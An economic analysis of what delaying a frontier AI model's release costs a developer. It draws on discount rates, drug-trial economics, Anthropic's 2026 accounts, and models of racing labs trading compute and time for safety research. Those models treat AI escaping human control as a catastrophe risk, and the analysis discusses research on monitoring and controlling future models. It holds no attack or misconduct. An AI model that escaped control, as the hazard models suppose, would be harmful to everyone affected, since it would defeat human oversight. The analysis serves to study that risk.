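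The tax evidence is probably the better guide for an AI developer, whose main investment is research. It gives little reason to expect a stock market listing to make a developer cut long-term research. But it doesn't show whether a listed developer would delay a finished model by a month, because a company can spend heavily on research and still rush its products out.

Investors have also funded technology companies through years of losses. The economist Michael Jensen used this in the 1980s to argue that the stock market isn't short-sighted, and he thought that pressure from shareholders mostly stopped managers from wasting money. Stein replied that young companies are a special case. When a firm's future depends on a product that it hasn't developed yet, investors learn little from current earnings and put little weight on them. He quotes a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We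 don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." In his formula, the value of *a* for a start-up is close to zero. With the other inputs unchanged, the return that managers demand falls from 16.7 to 12.2 percent.

Strong companies may face less pressure too. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) models managers whose firms have lost market value. Managers who know the trouble will pass signal this to investors by cutting investment to raise earnings. Firms with strong fundamentals don't need to send that signal, so they keep investing. If the same holds for AI, the developer that investors trust most is in the best position to announce a delay.

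### How AI developers raise their money

A large technology company can pay for a new AI model out of the profits of its other businesses, but a specialist AI developer may need new money from investors every year or two. Gormsen and Huber's method can't cover specialist developers while they remain private, because their data come from listed firms.

Evidence from other firms gives reasons to expect both higher and lower discount rates at AI developers. Firms use higher rates when their prospects are risky and they can't undo their investments, as with an AI developer that has committed billions to data centers. Strong competition is associated with lower rates, and AI developers compete so closely that a frontier model keeps its lead for only weeks. A rate of 10 to 15 percent seems a reasonable guess for a profitable technology company, though investors in a young AI company may well require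 a much higher one.

Part of a very high required return only compensates for the risk of failure. Investors who want to earn an average of 15 percent a year, and expect one in five of their companies to become worthless each year, need about 44 percent a year from the survivors. Whether a month's delay should also be discounted at 44 percent a year depends on the kind of failure they fear. Waiting adds risk if the company could collapse at any time, but it doesn't make the technology itself less likely to work.

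The bond market affects the cost of delay less than one might expect. A company's cost of capital is an average of what it pays on its debt, after tax, and what its shareholders require, weighted by how much of each it uses. Suppose a developer raises a fifth of its money by borrowing at 6 percent, its shareholders require 10 percent and the tax rate is 20 percent. Its cost of capital is then

0.2 × 0.8 × 6% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.96%

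If lenders became nervous and asked for 8 percent, the cost of capital would rise to 9.28 percent. For a product worth $10 billion, a month's delay would then cost about $2.4 million more than the original $71 million. Even a sharp rise in bond yields would hardly affect that developer's decision about a month of testing, if it could still borrow.

A developer may be unable to wait for its next round of funding if its models don't earn back their research costs, as Sevilla and colleagues estimate for GPT-5, because it then needs money from another source to pay for the next model. Stein treats a firm that must soon issue new shares much like a manager who is about to sell. If s goes from 2 to 10 percent in his formula, with a at 0.2, the return that managers demand rises to about 47 percent. This increase comes from the timing of the share sale, so it should fade once the firm has raised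 the money.

Investors who ignore a developer's earnings judge it by other measures, such as revenue growth or the number of users, and postponing a release hurts those measures immediately. Stein's reasoning about earnings should apply to any number that investors use to forecast a company's value. A loss-making developer may therefore face as much pressure over growth as it would otherwise face over profits, particularly in the months before it raises money or lists its shares.

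Private ownership doesn't guarantee a long horizon either. Graham (2022) surveyed finance chiefs for *Presidential Address* and found that companies consider their own forecasts reliable only two years ahead. A disaster that testing might prevent in the fifth year is well beyond the period they think they can forecast reliably.

### The cost of waiting at five rates

When revenue arrives late but in full, a delay of t years at discount rate r costs a fraction 1 − (1 + r)^(−t) of the product's value. A rate of 10 percent is a little above the average cost of capital in Gormsen and Huber's data, and 15 percent is close to the average hurdle rate. Rates of 30 and 50 percent represent a developer with very demanding investors or an urgent need for new money, and 3 percent represents an unusually patient funder.

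For a product worth $10 billion, a month's delay costs about $25 million at the lowest of these rates, $79 million at 10 percent and $332 million at the highest. Even at the highest rate, a week's delay costs less than 1 percent of the product's value, unless the developer also misses a sales window.

| Discount rate a year | One week | One month | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.06% | 0.25% | 1.5% |
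| 10% | 0.18% | 0.79% | 4.7% |
| 15% | 0.27% | 1.16% | 6.7% |
| 30% | 0.50% | 2.16% | 12.3% |
| 50% | 0.78% | 3.32% | 18.4% |

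## What months of testing cost in drug development

A company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Approval normally requires three phases of trials in people. Phase I checks safety and dosage in a small group, phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and phase III tests it on a much larger group. The process takes years, and since the 1970s economists have been estimating what those years cost.

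### Almost half the cost of a new drug

*Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) uses survey data from ten companies on 106 drugs that first entered human trials between 1995 and 2007. Only about one in eight drugs that start human trials reaches the market. Including spending on drugs that failed, companies spent $1,395 million for each approved drug, in 2013 dollars.

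They spent it long before they could sell anything. To include the cost of waiting, DiMasi and colleagues capitalize the spending, which means that they count each dollar as the amount it would have grown to by the approval date if investors had put it elsewhere:

capitalized cost = spending × (1 + r)^t

Here r is the cost of capital and t is the number of years between the spending and the approval. At 10.5 percent a year, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71. The total is $2,558 million per approved drug, of which $1,163 million, or 45 percent, is the cost of time. The total would be the same if all the money had been spent about six years before approval.

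The 10.5 percent rate is roughly the midpoint of the returns that investors in drug companies required between 1994 and 2010, which ranged from 9.4 to 11.8 percent after inflation. Other researchers use lower rates, such as the 8.1 percent in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*. At 8 percent, the survey's total would be $2,207 million.

Phase III illustrates the effect of the discount rate. It costs an average of $255 million for each drug that enters it. Suppose the company spends that evenly over 45 months and gets approval about seven weeks later, in line with the survey's average timings. The table compares the capitalized cost of this spending with the total for an approved drug.

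| Discount rate a year | Phase III, $255 million spent | Whole program, $1,395 million spent | Time's share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $282 million | $1,854 million | 25% |
| 10.5% | $314 million | $2,558 million | 45% |
| 15% | $342 million | $3,344 million | 58% |

Tripling the discount rate from 5 to 15 percent adds about a fifth to the cost of phase III but four fifths to the cost of the whole program, because companies spend the earliest money up to a decade before approval.

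One more month of delay at the end of development would add about $8 million to the cost of an approved drug at a 5 percent discount rate, $21 million at 10.5 percent and $39 million at 15 percent. Tripling the rate makes the month about five times as expensive because a higher rate also increases the accumulated cost to which it applies.

Some critics reject the time cost altogether. Marcia Angell, a physician who has written about the industry, argued that drug companies must spend money on research to stay in business. DiMasi and colleagues reply that research is an investment like any other. They are right as far as decisions about delay go, because investors could have used the money elsewhere. But the $1,163 million includes the wait during laboratory research and trials of whether the drug works, as well as during safety testing. It also doesn't measure what another month would cost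 a company with a finished drug, since that depends on future sales and not on past spending.

### What a day of delay costs

For decades, people in the industry said that a day's delay cost $4 million or more in lost sales. That figure came from dividing the yearly sales of a 1990s blockbuster by 365. In *How Much Does a Day of Delay in a Clinical Trial Really Cost?*, Getz (2024) gives a much lower estimate of about $500,000 from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. The Tufts team divided the total sales of each of 645 drugs launched since 2000 by its days on the market.

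The estimate is uncertain. Smith, DiMasi and Getz (2025), in *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development*, also cover 645 drugs but put the figure at $800,000, without explaining the difference. Sales also vary widely between drugs. According to Healthcare Economist's *Time is money* (2024), 37.7 percent of the drugs sold more than $1 million a day and 3.1 percent more than $7 million. Those shares alone imply an average above $560,000 a day. The headline figure may be lower because the team left out drugs with extreme sales.

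Each day of delay costs far less in trial expenses than in lost sales. Across 409 trial budgets, the direct cost averaged about $40,000 a day for phase II and III trials, and nearly $56,000 for phase III alone. Getz notes that these figures exclude the company's own staff and infrastructure. If lost sales are $500,000 a day, a 30-day delay costs $15 million in sales and $1.2 million in direct trial expenses.

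A day's delay loses a day's sales only if the selling period ends on a fixed date, as it roughly does when a patent expires and cheap copies arrive. Suppose a drug sells a steady $500,000 a day for the 14 years before that date. A one-day delay costs the company $500,000 in present value. At a discount rate of 10.5 percent, about $376,000 of that comes from receiving all the other sales a day later. The remaining $124,000 is the present value of the last day's sales, which the company never makes. At 5 percent, the two parts are almost equal. Real sales usually start low and climb, so the day lost at the end may be worth much more than the first day.

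A delay costs less while the drug might still fail. By the survey's figures, a drug entering phase III has a 56 percent chance of approval, and approval is nearly four years away. After adjusting for that chance and discounting at 10.5 percent a year, a day lost at the start of phase III costs about $190,000 in expected sales. A day lost at the start of phase I costs about $26,000.

### What companies pay to save four months

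Companies also buy and sell faster reviews. A priority review voucher entitles its holder to an FDA review in about six months instead of ten. The FDA gives vouchers to companies that win approval for certain treatments, including drugs for rare childhood diseases, and a company can sell its voucher or use it on a different drug. 이 (2026) explains in *우선심사 바우처*, a Korean guide to the system, that the voucher doesn't change the drug's chance of approval and that the user pays the FDA a separate fee.

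The FDA's voucher program for rare childhood diseases dates from 2012 and has produced 63 vouchers, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA's rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill*. Congress let it lapse in late 2024 and revived it in February 2026. The FDA has resumed awarding the vouchers and can continue until 30 September 2029, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Grants First Voucher Under Restored Pediatric Disease Program* (2026). In November, the agency shelved a separate scheme, the commissioner's priority vouchers, after experts had questioned how it chose the recipients, according to Barrie's *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice* (2026).

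Voucher prices in 2026 have stayed close to $200 million. Cyprium Therapeutics, a subsidiary of Fortress Biotech, sold one for $205 million (Fierce Pharma, *Fortress sells FDA voucher for $205M after Zycubo approval last month*), about a month after Jazz Pharmaceuticals announced a sale at $200 million. In the autumn, Egetis Therapeutics agreed to sell one for $190 million, and Ultragenyx signed a deal for $203 million on 8 October (secwatch.observer, *Ultragenyx to sell FDA rare pediatric disease PRV for $203M in cash*, 2026).

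A price of $200 million for four months is about $1.6 million a day, more than three times the Tufts estimate of a day's sales. The two figures are compatible because companies buy vouchers only for drugs they expect to sell unusually well. The buyer must think four months are worth at least the price plus the fee. The sale also shows that the seller has no drug of its own for which four months are worth that much.

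Discounting alone would rarely justify paying $200 million for a voucher. Farmer and Khmelnitskaya (2026) use stock market reactions to drug news to estimate that the average drug from a smaller company is worth $2.16 billion. If all of its revenue arrived four months late, the delay would cost about $35 million at a discount rate of 5 percent, $71 million at 10.5 percent and $98 million at 15 percent. At 10.5 percent, a drug would have to be worth about $6.1 billion for the delay to cost $200 million. A less valuable drug could justify the voucher's price if the company would otherwise lose sales to patent expiry or to a rival.

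The buyer's discount rate therefore can't be calculated from the price. The price also depends on how many vouchers are for sale, so a larger supply could lower it even if delay cost companies just as much. And it includes what the buyer gains by overtaking its rivals. If the FDA took four months longer to review every drug, each company would lose less than a voucher's price suggests, because its rivals would wait too.

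### Adding the lost time back to the patent

A US patent normally lasts 20 years from the date of application, and companies usually apply long before a drug is ready for sale, so testing uses up part of the patent's term. The Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984 gives some of that time back. A company can extend one patent on a new drug by half the time between the start of human trials and the application for approval, plus all of the time the FDA spends reviewing that application. The law deducts any period when the company didn't pursue approval diligently.

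It also caps the extension at five years, and the extended patent can't run for more than 14 years after approval.

The average drug in the survey of ten companies comes close to both the five-year limit on patent extensions and the 14-year limit on patent life after approval. It spent 80.8 months between its first human trial and the marketing application, and 16 months under review. If the company already held the patent when trials began, the drug would qualify for an extension of 56.4 months, or 4.7 years. If the company had applied for the patent when it first made the compound, 9.3 years would remain at approval, and the extension would bring the total to almost exactly 14 years.

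For each extra month of trials, a company normally gets back half a month of patent protection, but it gets nothing back once its extension reaches the five-year limit. If the 14-year limit has cut the extension short, the company can lose a month of the original patent without losing any protection, because it can use more of the extension.

If the drug sells $500,000 a day for 14 years, restoring a full day of patent reduces the cost of a day's delay to $376,000 at a 10.5 percent discount rate and to $247,000 at 5 percent. Restoration is worth twice as much to the company with the lower rate because the day comes back at the end of the patent, 14 years later, so an impatient company still has a strong reason to hurry.

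Patent term restoration makes delay cheaper for the company without reducing the testing. Patients and insurers pay for it, since they wait longer for cheap copies. Some protection starts at approval, so longer testing doesn't shorten it. Biologic drugs, which manufacturers make from living cells, get 12 years of protection against close copies from that date.

### Where AI differs

A drug company's rivals can't skip phase III and start selling in the United States either. The required trials therefore don't by themselves put one company behind another, but an extra month of testing that a company adds voluntarily does. AI developers mostly decide for themselves how long to test, so much of their testing resembles that voluntary month. In Gan's model of an AI race, a rule like the FDA's would remove most of what a developer loses by waiting.

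Patents and long product lives also make medicine a poor guide to the role of discounting in AI. Suppose a product sold steadily for four months, about as long as GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship, and sales then stopped on a fixed date. Discounting at 10.5 percent would account for only about 3 percent of the cost of a day's delay, compared with 75 percent for the 14-year drug. Ending sales a day later would recover almost all of the rest, but the end date depends on when rivals release better models, and extending a patent wouldn't stop them. A government customer could restore lost sales time on a smaller scale by starting a contract's term on the day of release instead of on a fixed date.

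Drugs and AI models also differ in whom they can harm. A dangerous drug mostly hurts the patients who take it, and trials expose a limited number of volunteers first. An AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon could hurt millions of people who had never used it. An AI developer may therefore take less of the harm into account than a drug company does. Delay harms people in medicine as well, because patients have to wait for good drugs they need.

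In one respect, AI developers get more out of testing than drug companies do. A drug company can't redesign a molecule after a bad phase III trial without starting over, whereas OpenAI sent SecureBio updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra a week after receiving its first findings. AI developers could also do more of their testing early. A day lost at the start of phase I costs a drug company about a twentieth as much as a day lost just before launch, which is when outside testers usually get access to an AI model.

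## What weeks of delay cost an AI developer

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public in November 2026. With those figures and a few assumptions, we can estimate what a month's delay costs a leading AI developer. Most of the cost is lost sales, because a late model has less time as the newest one. Discounting adds little unless the delay postpones all of the company's future sales.

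### Sales that a late model misses

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, rose from $47 billion in May (Fortune, 2026) to about $81 billion by 31 October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). The October figure equals $6.75 billion a month, and the increase since May amounts to growth of roughly 10 percent a month.

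Suppose a developer of this size has a new flagship model ready. Without it, sales would stay at $6.75 billion a month; with it, they would grow by 10 percent a month. Suppose also that the next model replaces it four months after the planned release date, even if the release is late. Four months is about as long as GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship. Released on time, the new model would bring in $7.46 billion of extra sales. Released a month late, it would bring in $4.33 billion. The developer would lose $3.13 billion, or 42 percent, because it would miss the fourth month of growth, when extra sales would have been highest. A week's delay would lose roughly a quarter as much.

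If the full $7.46 billion instead arrived a month late, its present value would fall by $59 million at a discount rate of 10 percent a year and by $86 million at 15 percent.

The example probably overstates the new model's effect on sales, because a fast-growing company also wins customers with its old models. If sales would grow by 5 percent a month without the new model and 10 percent with it, a month's delay loses about $1.6 billion, which is still some fifty times the cost of discounting. These figures are for sales, not profits, but a developer that has already paid for its computing power saves little by selling less of it.

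Both estimates depend heavily on the fixed end date. If the developer also postpones every later model by a month, each model keeps its full time as flagship, but the profits from it arrive a month late. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it priced its shares on 18 November (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Discounting that value for a month at 10 percent a year reduces it by $11.9 billion. This is a ceiling on the cost of discounting alone, since existing products would keep earning during the month.

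The delay's direct cost of $11.9 billion is only 0.8 percent of the company's value. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that prediction markets' estimate of Anthropic's value fell by about 4 percent on the news of its third-quarter revenue. Revenue had grown by nearly half in three months, but investors had hoped for more. A developer that worries about its share price may therefore fear what investors will infer from a delay more than the delay's direct cost.

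### Computing power, running losses and interest

AI developers sign contracts for computing power years ahead and must keep paying while a model is delayed. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and $451.6 billion of that is due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. That averages about $9 billion a month, more than the company's sales in October. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that a September draft of the prospectus listed $518 billion of computing power that Anthropic largely cannot cancel. Its contract for SpaceX's Colossus data centers costs $1.25 billion a month and can be ended with 90 days' notice, according to the investment site inter.capital, but that notice period is too long to reduce the bill for a one-month delay.

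However, a delay doesn't add to bills that a developer would pay anyway. It wastes that money only if chips sit idle, and Anthropic's probably wouldn't. The company describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research and customers, and says that demand has usually exceeded supply. Anthropic could use chips meant for the new model to run the old one or do research.

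A halt to research would be more expensive. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and at least 73 percent of its computing budget in the first half of the year went to work other than serving paying customers. Stopping all of that work for a month would have wasted about $1.35 billion, assuming Anthropic could neither sell the idle capacity nor use it for safety research. The bill has grown since, as short-term rentals alone cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter.

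The price of a multi-year contract already covers the value the chips lose as they age. A developer that owned $10 billion of chips and wrote them off evenly over an assumed five years would lose $167 million of their value each month. It would lose that with or without a delay, so ageing, too, adds to the cost of a delay only if the chips are idle.

Anthropic could easily afford the wait. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, or $189 million a month, but only because of $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion, enough to cover two years of operating expenses at the third quarter's level even with no sales. At an assumed 6 percent a year, a month's interest on a month's operating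 expenses would be only $29 million.

The table puts the parts side by side for a developer of Anthropic's size.

| Part of the cost | Main assumption | One month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting on the new model's extra sales | 10% a year; all sales arrive a month late | $0.03–0.06 billion |
| Sales lost to a fixed replacement date | The model drives half or all of the growth | $1.6–3.1 billion |
| Idle computing power | None idle, or everything except work for paying customers | $0–1.4 billion |
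| Interest on a month's operating expenses | 6% a year | $0.03 billion |
| Discounting on the whole company | 10% a year; all future earnings arrive a month late | $11.9 billion |

The rows can't be added together, because interest and discounting both measure the price of waiting for money, and a total would count it twice. Unlike the second row, the last row also assumes that later models are delayed. A developer with only a few months' cash would be in a different position from Anthropic, because it might fail before its late model earned anything.

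### How much of a lead a month uses up

The assumed replacement date is a proxy for what rivals do, and researchers have measured how far behind some rivals are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If both followers kept their pace, a 30-day delay would use up about a third of the lead over Kimi and a sixth of the lead over Ergo.

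Other measurements give longer leads. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private figures may be closer to what customers experience. Measured by the private tests, a month's delay uses up only about a tenth of the lead.

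All these gaps are measured from the best proprietary model, which most developers don't have. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, it scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead, at 58, so Anthropic had a narrow lead, but OpenAI and Google had no lead to give up for testing. For a developer in that position, a month's delay could mean selling the weaker product for a month.

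Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of what that costs. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters, but by only $5.4 billion between the second and third. Mowshowitz blames the slower growth partly on models that customers liked less than OpenAI's, though he also mentions complaints about data retention and a possible summer lull. If revenue had risen by $6.8 billion again, it would have been $1.4 billion higher for the quarter, or about half a billion dollars a month. If it had grown by 144 percent again, as it did in the second quarter, it would have been $11.3 billion higher. The lower figure is easier to believe, because Anthropic was already short of computing power and probably couldn't have served that many more customers.

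Competition also lowers prices. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. A developer that releases late may have to offer bigger discounts to keep its customers, and the table above doesn't include them. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47 percent in this weak quarter, so customers evidently don't all leave as soon as a rival's model is better.

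### Safety work that runs beside development

A developer can avoid some of this delay by doing safety work while it is still building the next model. Final tests on a finished model, repairs and repeat tests all add calendar time. Research on monitoring or controlling future models can continue during development, using computing power instead of time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks where that computing power should come from.

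In Gan's model, a lab starts by giving 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. It takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts. The chance of losing control of AI along the way is 75 percent, a judgment Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from then on.

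Taking the extra computing power for safety from customers does not delay any model. Gan raises the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent and cuts the customers' share to 35.2 percent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Customers lose 22 percent of their computing power but only 11.5 percent of the value of their services, because Gan assumes that the last unit of computing power is worth half as much as the average unit. If Anthropic's sales fell by the same 11.5 percent, it would lose about $0.8 billion a month. This conversion is rough because Gan measures services with an index, not in dollars.

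Starting safety work early helps further. A lab that spends about 26 percent on safety until capability is 30 percent of the way to its endpoint, and then returns to 5 percent, lowers the chance to 52 percent with the same loss of services. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come, and customers lose less early on, while models are weak and chips are scarce. A developer that leaves its safety work until just before release gives up this advantage and also bears the losses from delay.

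If the computing power comes from capability research, every later model is delayed. The speed of research in the model rises with the square root of the computing power it gets. If a lab keeps a constant share x of its computing power in research, it finishes after T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83/m, with m = √(x/0.5)

At a research share of 50 percent, m is 1 and T is 18 months. Cutting the share to 40 percent delays the finish by about 1.3 months, and cutting it to 25 percent delays it by 4.1 months. Gan assumes that the lab's stock of chips doubles every six months, so a slower lab reaches each later stage with more computing power. Without that growth, the delay at 25 percent would be 7.5 months.

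The delay gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new capability arrives, so taking a unit of computing power from research cuts cumulative hazard by 25 percent more than taking one from customers. But if safety research produced less than about a sixth of what Gan assumes, taking computing power from customers would cut the hazard more, because a slower lab spends more months exposed to each dangerous system.

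Gan then compares the hazard removed with the services that customers lose. With the starting shares, and if customers can use all the chips that research no longer needs at the end, customers should give up the computing power. If research takes more than 64 percent of the total, capability work should slow instead. Anthropic's share is 73 percent, so on these accounts Gan would have it slow its capability work. But the 73 percent also covers free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 percent. Anthropic estimates, from rough labels for a single week in 2026, that safety work got about 6 percent of its research computing power.

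The discount rate accounts for almost none of the loss from slower research in Gan's model. Gan sets it at 3 percent a year, which reduces the value of services by a quarter of a percent for each month of waiting. Growth in computing power alone raises their value by almost 6 percent over the same month. Nearly all of the loss comes from customers waiting longer for much better services.

Rivals could be a bigger obstacle. The model lets the lab fall up to 12 months behind its full-speed schedule, on the assumption that a rival needs about a year to catch up. Raschka and Epoch AI measured gaps of only three to four months. All the rules Gan recommends use less than the full 12 months, but the slowest rule delays some capabilities by 5.5 months, longer than either gap.

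### Testing times and release decisions

GPT-4's testers had six months, which is longer than GPT-5 spent as OpenAI's flagship. A developer that tested a model for that long today might have to replace it before selling it. The rising cost of delay is one plausible reason some testers of later models got only days. Another is that developers have automated some tests and can reuse earlier ones on a model that differs little from the last.

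Anthropic has held models back too. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, citing the model's hacking ability. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, so the public waited six to ten weeks. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent that quarter, and it made an operating profit of $974 million. It might have earned more with an open release in April, but it still grew while keeping its strongest model from most customers.

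In its registration statement, Anthropic told investors that it has released some models late, or to only some customers at first, to give its safeguards time to catch up. The Mythos release fits that account, but it would also have suited a company without enough chips to serve everyone, so we can't tell from this case alone how much Anthropic would give up for safety. A stricter test would be a long delay to a model the company had the capacity to sell while a rival was catching up.

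Gan argues that Anthropic could sell more computing power to customers than it does, but keeps the chips in research because it values research above the revenue they would bring in. Part of that value lies in staying ahead of rivals. If Gan is right, Anthropic already gives up money today for results later, which is the opposite of what a high discount rate would lead it to do. But a company that is patient about money can still be unwilling to slow its research.

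Anthropic also changed its public commitment to pause in 2026. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow capability development only if the whole industry does. He thinks it also expects to lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve AI. Rijo quotes a warning Anthropic added in November that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic progress driven by AI. If AI does speed up research that much, a month's pause will set a developer back further than it does now. Companies write registration statements partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they tend to list every danger to the business. Even so, the reason for not slowing down alone is competition, which cheaper capital wouldn't remove.

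Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think the companies should wait much longer. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

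Those replies concern two kinds of delay, and one sets the developer back much more than the other. If a developer withholds a model from customers but still uses it for research, it loses sales, but its research doesn't slow down. If it also stops using the model internally, it loses research time and possibly its lead. Withholding the model only from customers protects the public from misuse, but doesn't reduce the danger the model poses inside the company.

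## The safety gain a racing developer demands for one more month

A lab that waits receives its money later, and if it has rivals, it can also lose its lead. Gan models three equally matched AI labs and calculates how large a cut in danger each would demand before accepting another month of delay. Most of the cut they demand is due to the fear of losing to a rival, and only a small part is due to discounting. This result assumes a discount rate of 3 percent a year. At the higher rates companies use, discounting accounts for a much larger share.

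### How the labs race

The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts. As in Gan's model of computing power, this period lasts 18 months for a lab that puts half its computing power into capability research. Here each lab chooses its own share for capability research and keeps it fixed throughout the race. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

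*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes two kinds of danger that the labs face. State hazard grows with time because a system in use could escape control in any month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system and depends on how far capability advances, not on how long that takes. Gan compares the two to a climber's danger from each day spent high up and from each stretch climbed. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the payoff of every lab.

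If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize. Each lab's chance of winning depends only on when it arrives relative to the others. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^k, where k is the contest sensitivity. Gan sets k at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by 2.5. Against two rivals who arrive together, that lead raises the chance of winning from 33 to 55 percent. If k were zero, every lab would have the same chance, and if k were very high, the first lab to arrive would almost certainly win.

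Each lab maximizes the payoff given earlier, in which the cumulative hazard comes from all the labs together and the discounting runs to the lab's own arrival date. Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. The prize share, s, is the prize as a fraction of everything the three labs stand to gain, so here it is one half.

Several other inputs come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The example has three frontier companies and a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI, which strict risk limits might reduce to about 40 percent. The forecasters offer these numbers "for the sake of example" and say they are "highly uncertain" about the speed and the danger. Gan sets the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to that 40 percent. Gan acknowledges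 that nobody has measured this productivity.

Gan also assumes that racing labs put 50 percent of their computing power into research. This is reasonable for a large lab, since OpenAI devoted about three quarters of its spending on computing to research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, according to estimates Gan cites elsewhere.

### How much danger a month removes

Gan's "value of a month", V, is how much each month of delay reduces cumulative hazard when all labs slow down together, minus the added danger from longer exposure to existing systems.

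At the racing speed, the extra knowledge cuts cumulative hazard by 0.108 per month of delay and the longer exposure adds 0.026. V is therefore about 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3 percent a month. This is a cut in cumulative hazard, not in percentage points of probability, so a 75 percent chance of catastrophe would fall to about 72.8 percent.

V shrinks as the labs slow down, because less danger is left to remove. It is about 5 percent a month when the takeoff period lasts 28 months, and only 0.25 percent when it lasts 69 months. Labs keep slowing down until V falls to the gain they require.

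### What the lab requires

Suppose all three labs are racing and one of them considers arriving a month later. At Gan's discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, the delay reduces the lab's payoff by 0.25 percent. It also lowers the lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which reduces its expected payoff by another 2.5 percent, for a total loss of 2.75 percent.

In return, the lab gets some extra safety. But it produces only a third of the total hazard, so if it waits alone, the total falls by only a third of V. For the month to be worthwhile, a third of V must be at least 2.75 percent, which means that V must be at least 8.25 percent. For any number of labs, N, the condition is

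V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)s

The race is in equilibrium when the two sides are equal. The right side, which Gan calls a hurdle, is the safety gain the lab requires. With a single lab, it equals r, as it did for a developer without rivals.

With three labs, the lab's own discounting makes up 0.25 of the 8.25 points, the hazard externality, (N − 1)r, adds 0.5, and the contest effect, k(N − 1)s, adds the remaining 7.5. The externality arises because the other two labs benefit from the cut in hazard as much as the lab that waits, but that lab ignores their benefit when deciding. If the lab neither discounted nor feared losing the prize, it would lose nothing by waiting, so it would wait even for a third of the benefit.

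If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, the labs arrive together. Delay then doesn't lower any lab's chance of winning, and each month of it cuts the hazard by the full V. The only remaining drawback is discounting, so the required gain drops to 0.25 percent a month, one thirty-third of what a racing lab demands.

The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the best common rule, they put only 0.06 percent of their computing power into research and finish in 69 months with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. By month 69, that share is more computing power than a racing lab uses for research in its first month, because each lab has about 2,900 times as many chips as at the start. The result therefore depends on chips accumulating at that pace for almost six years. It also leaves out foreign rivals, for whom Gan separately considers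 a 12-month limit on delay.

Even this rule is best only for the labs. Gan's calculation leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and what consumers would gain from getting better AI sooner.

### More labs, more safety work and unilateral restraint

Adding labs raises the required gain. Two labs would each demand 5.0 percent a month and take 27.7 months to finish, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four labs would each demand 10.6 percent, put everything except the 5 percent for safety into research, and finish in 14.6 months, with an 81 percent chance of catastrophe. Because each added lab brings its own chips, the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a regulator split one company in two.

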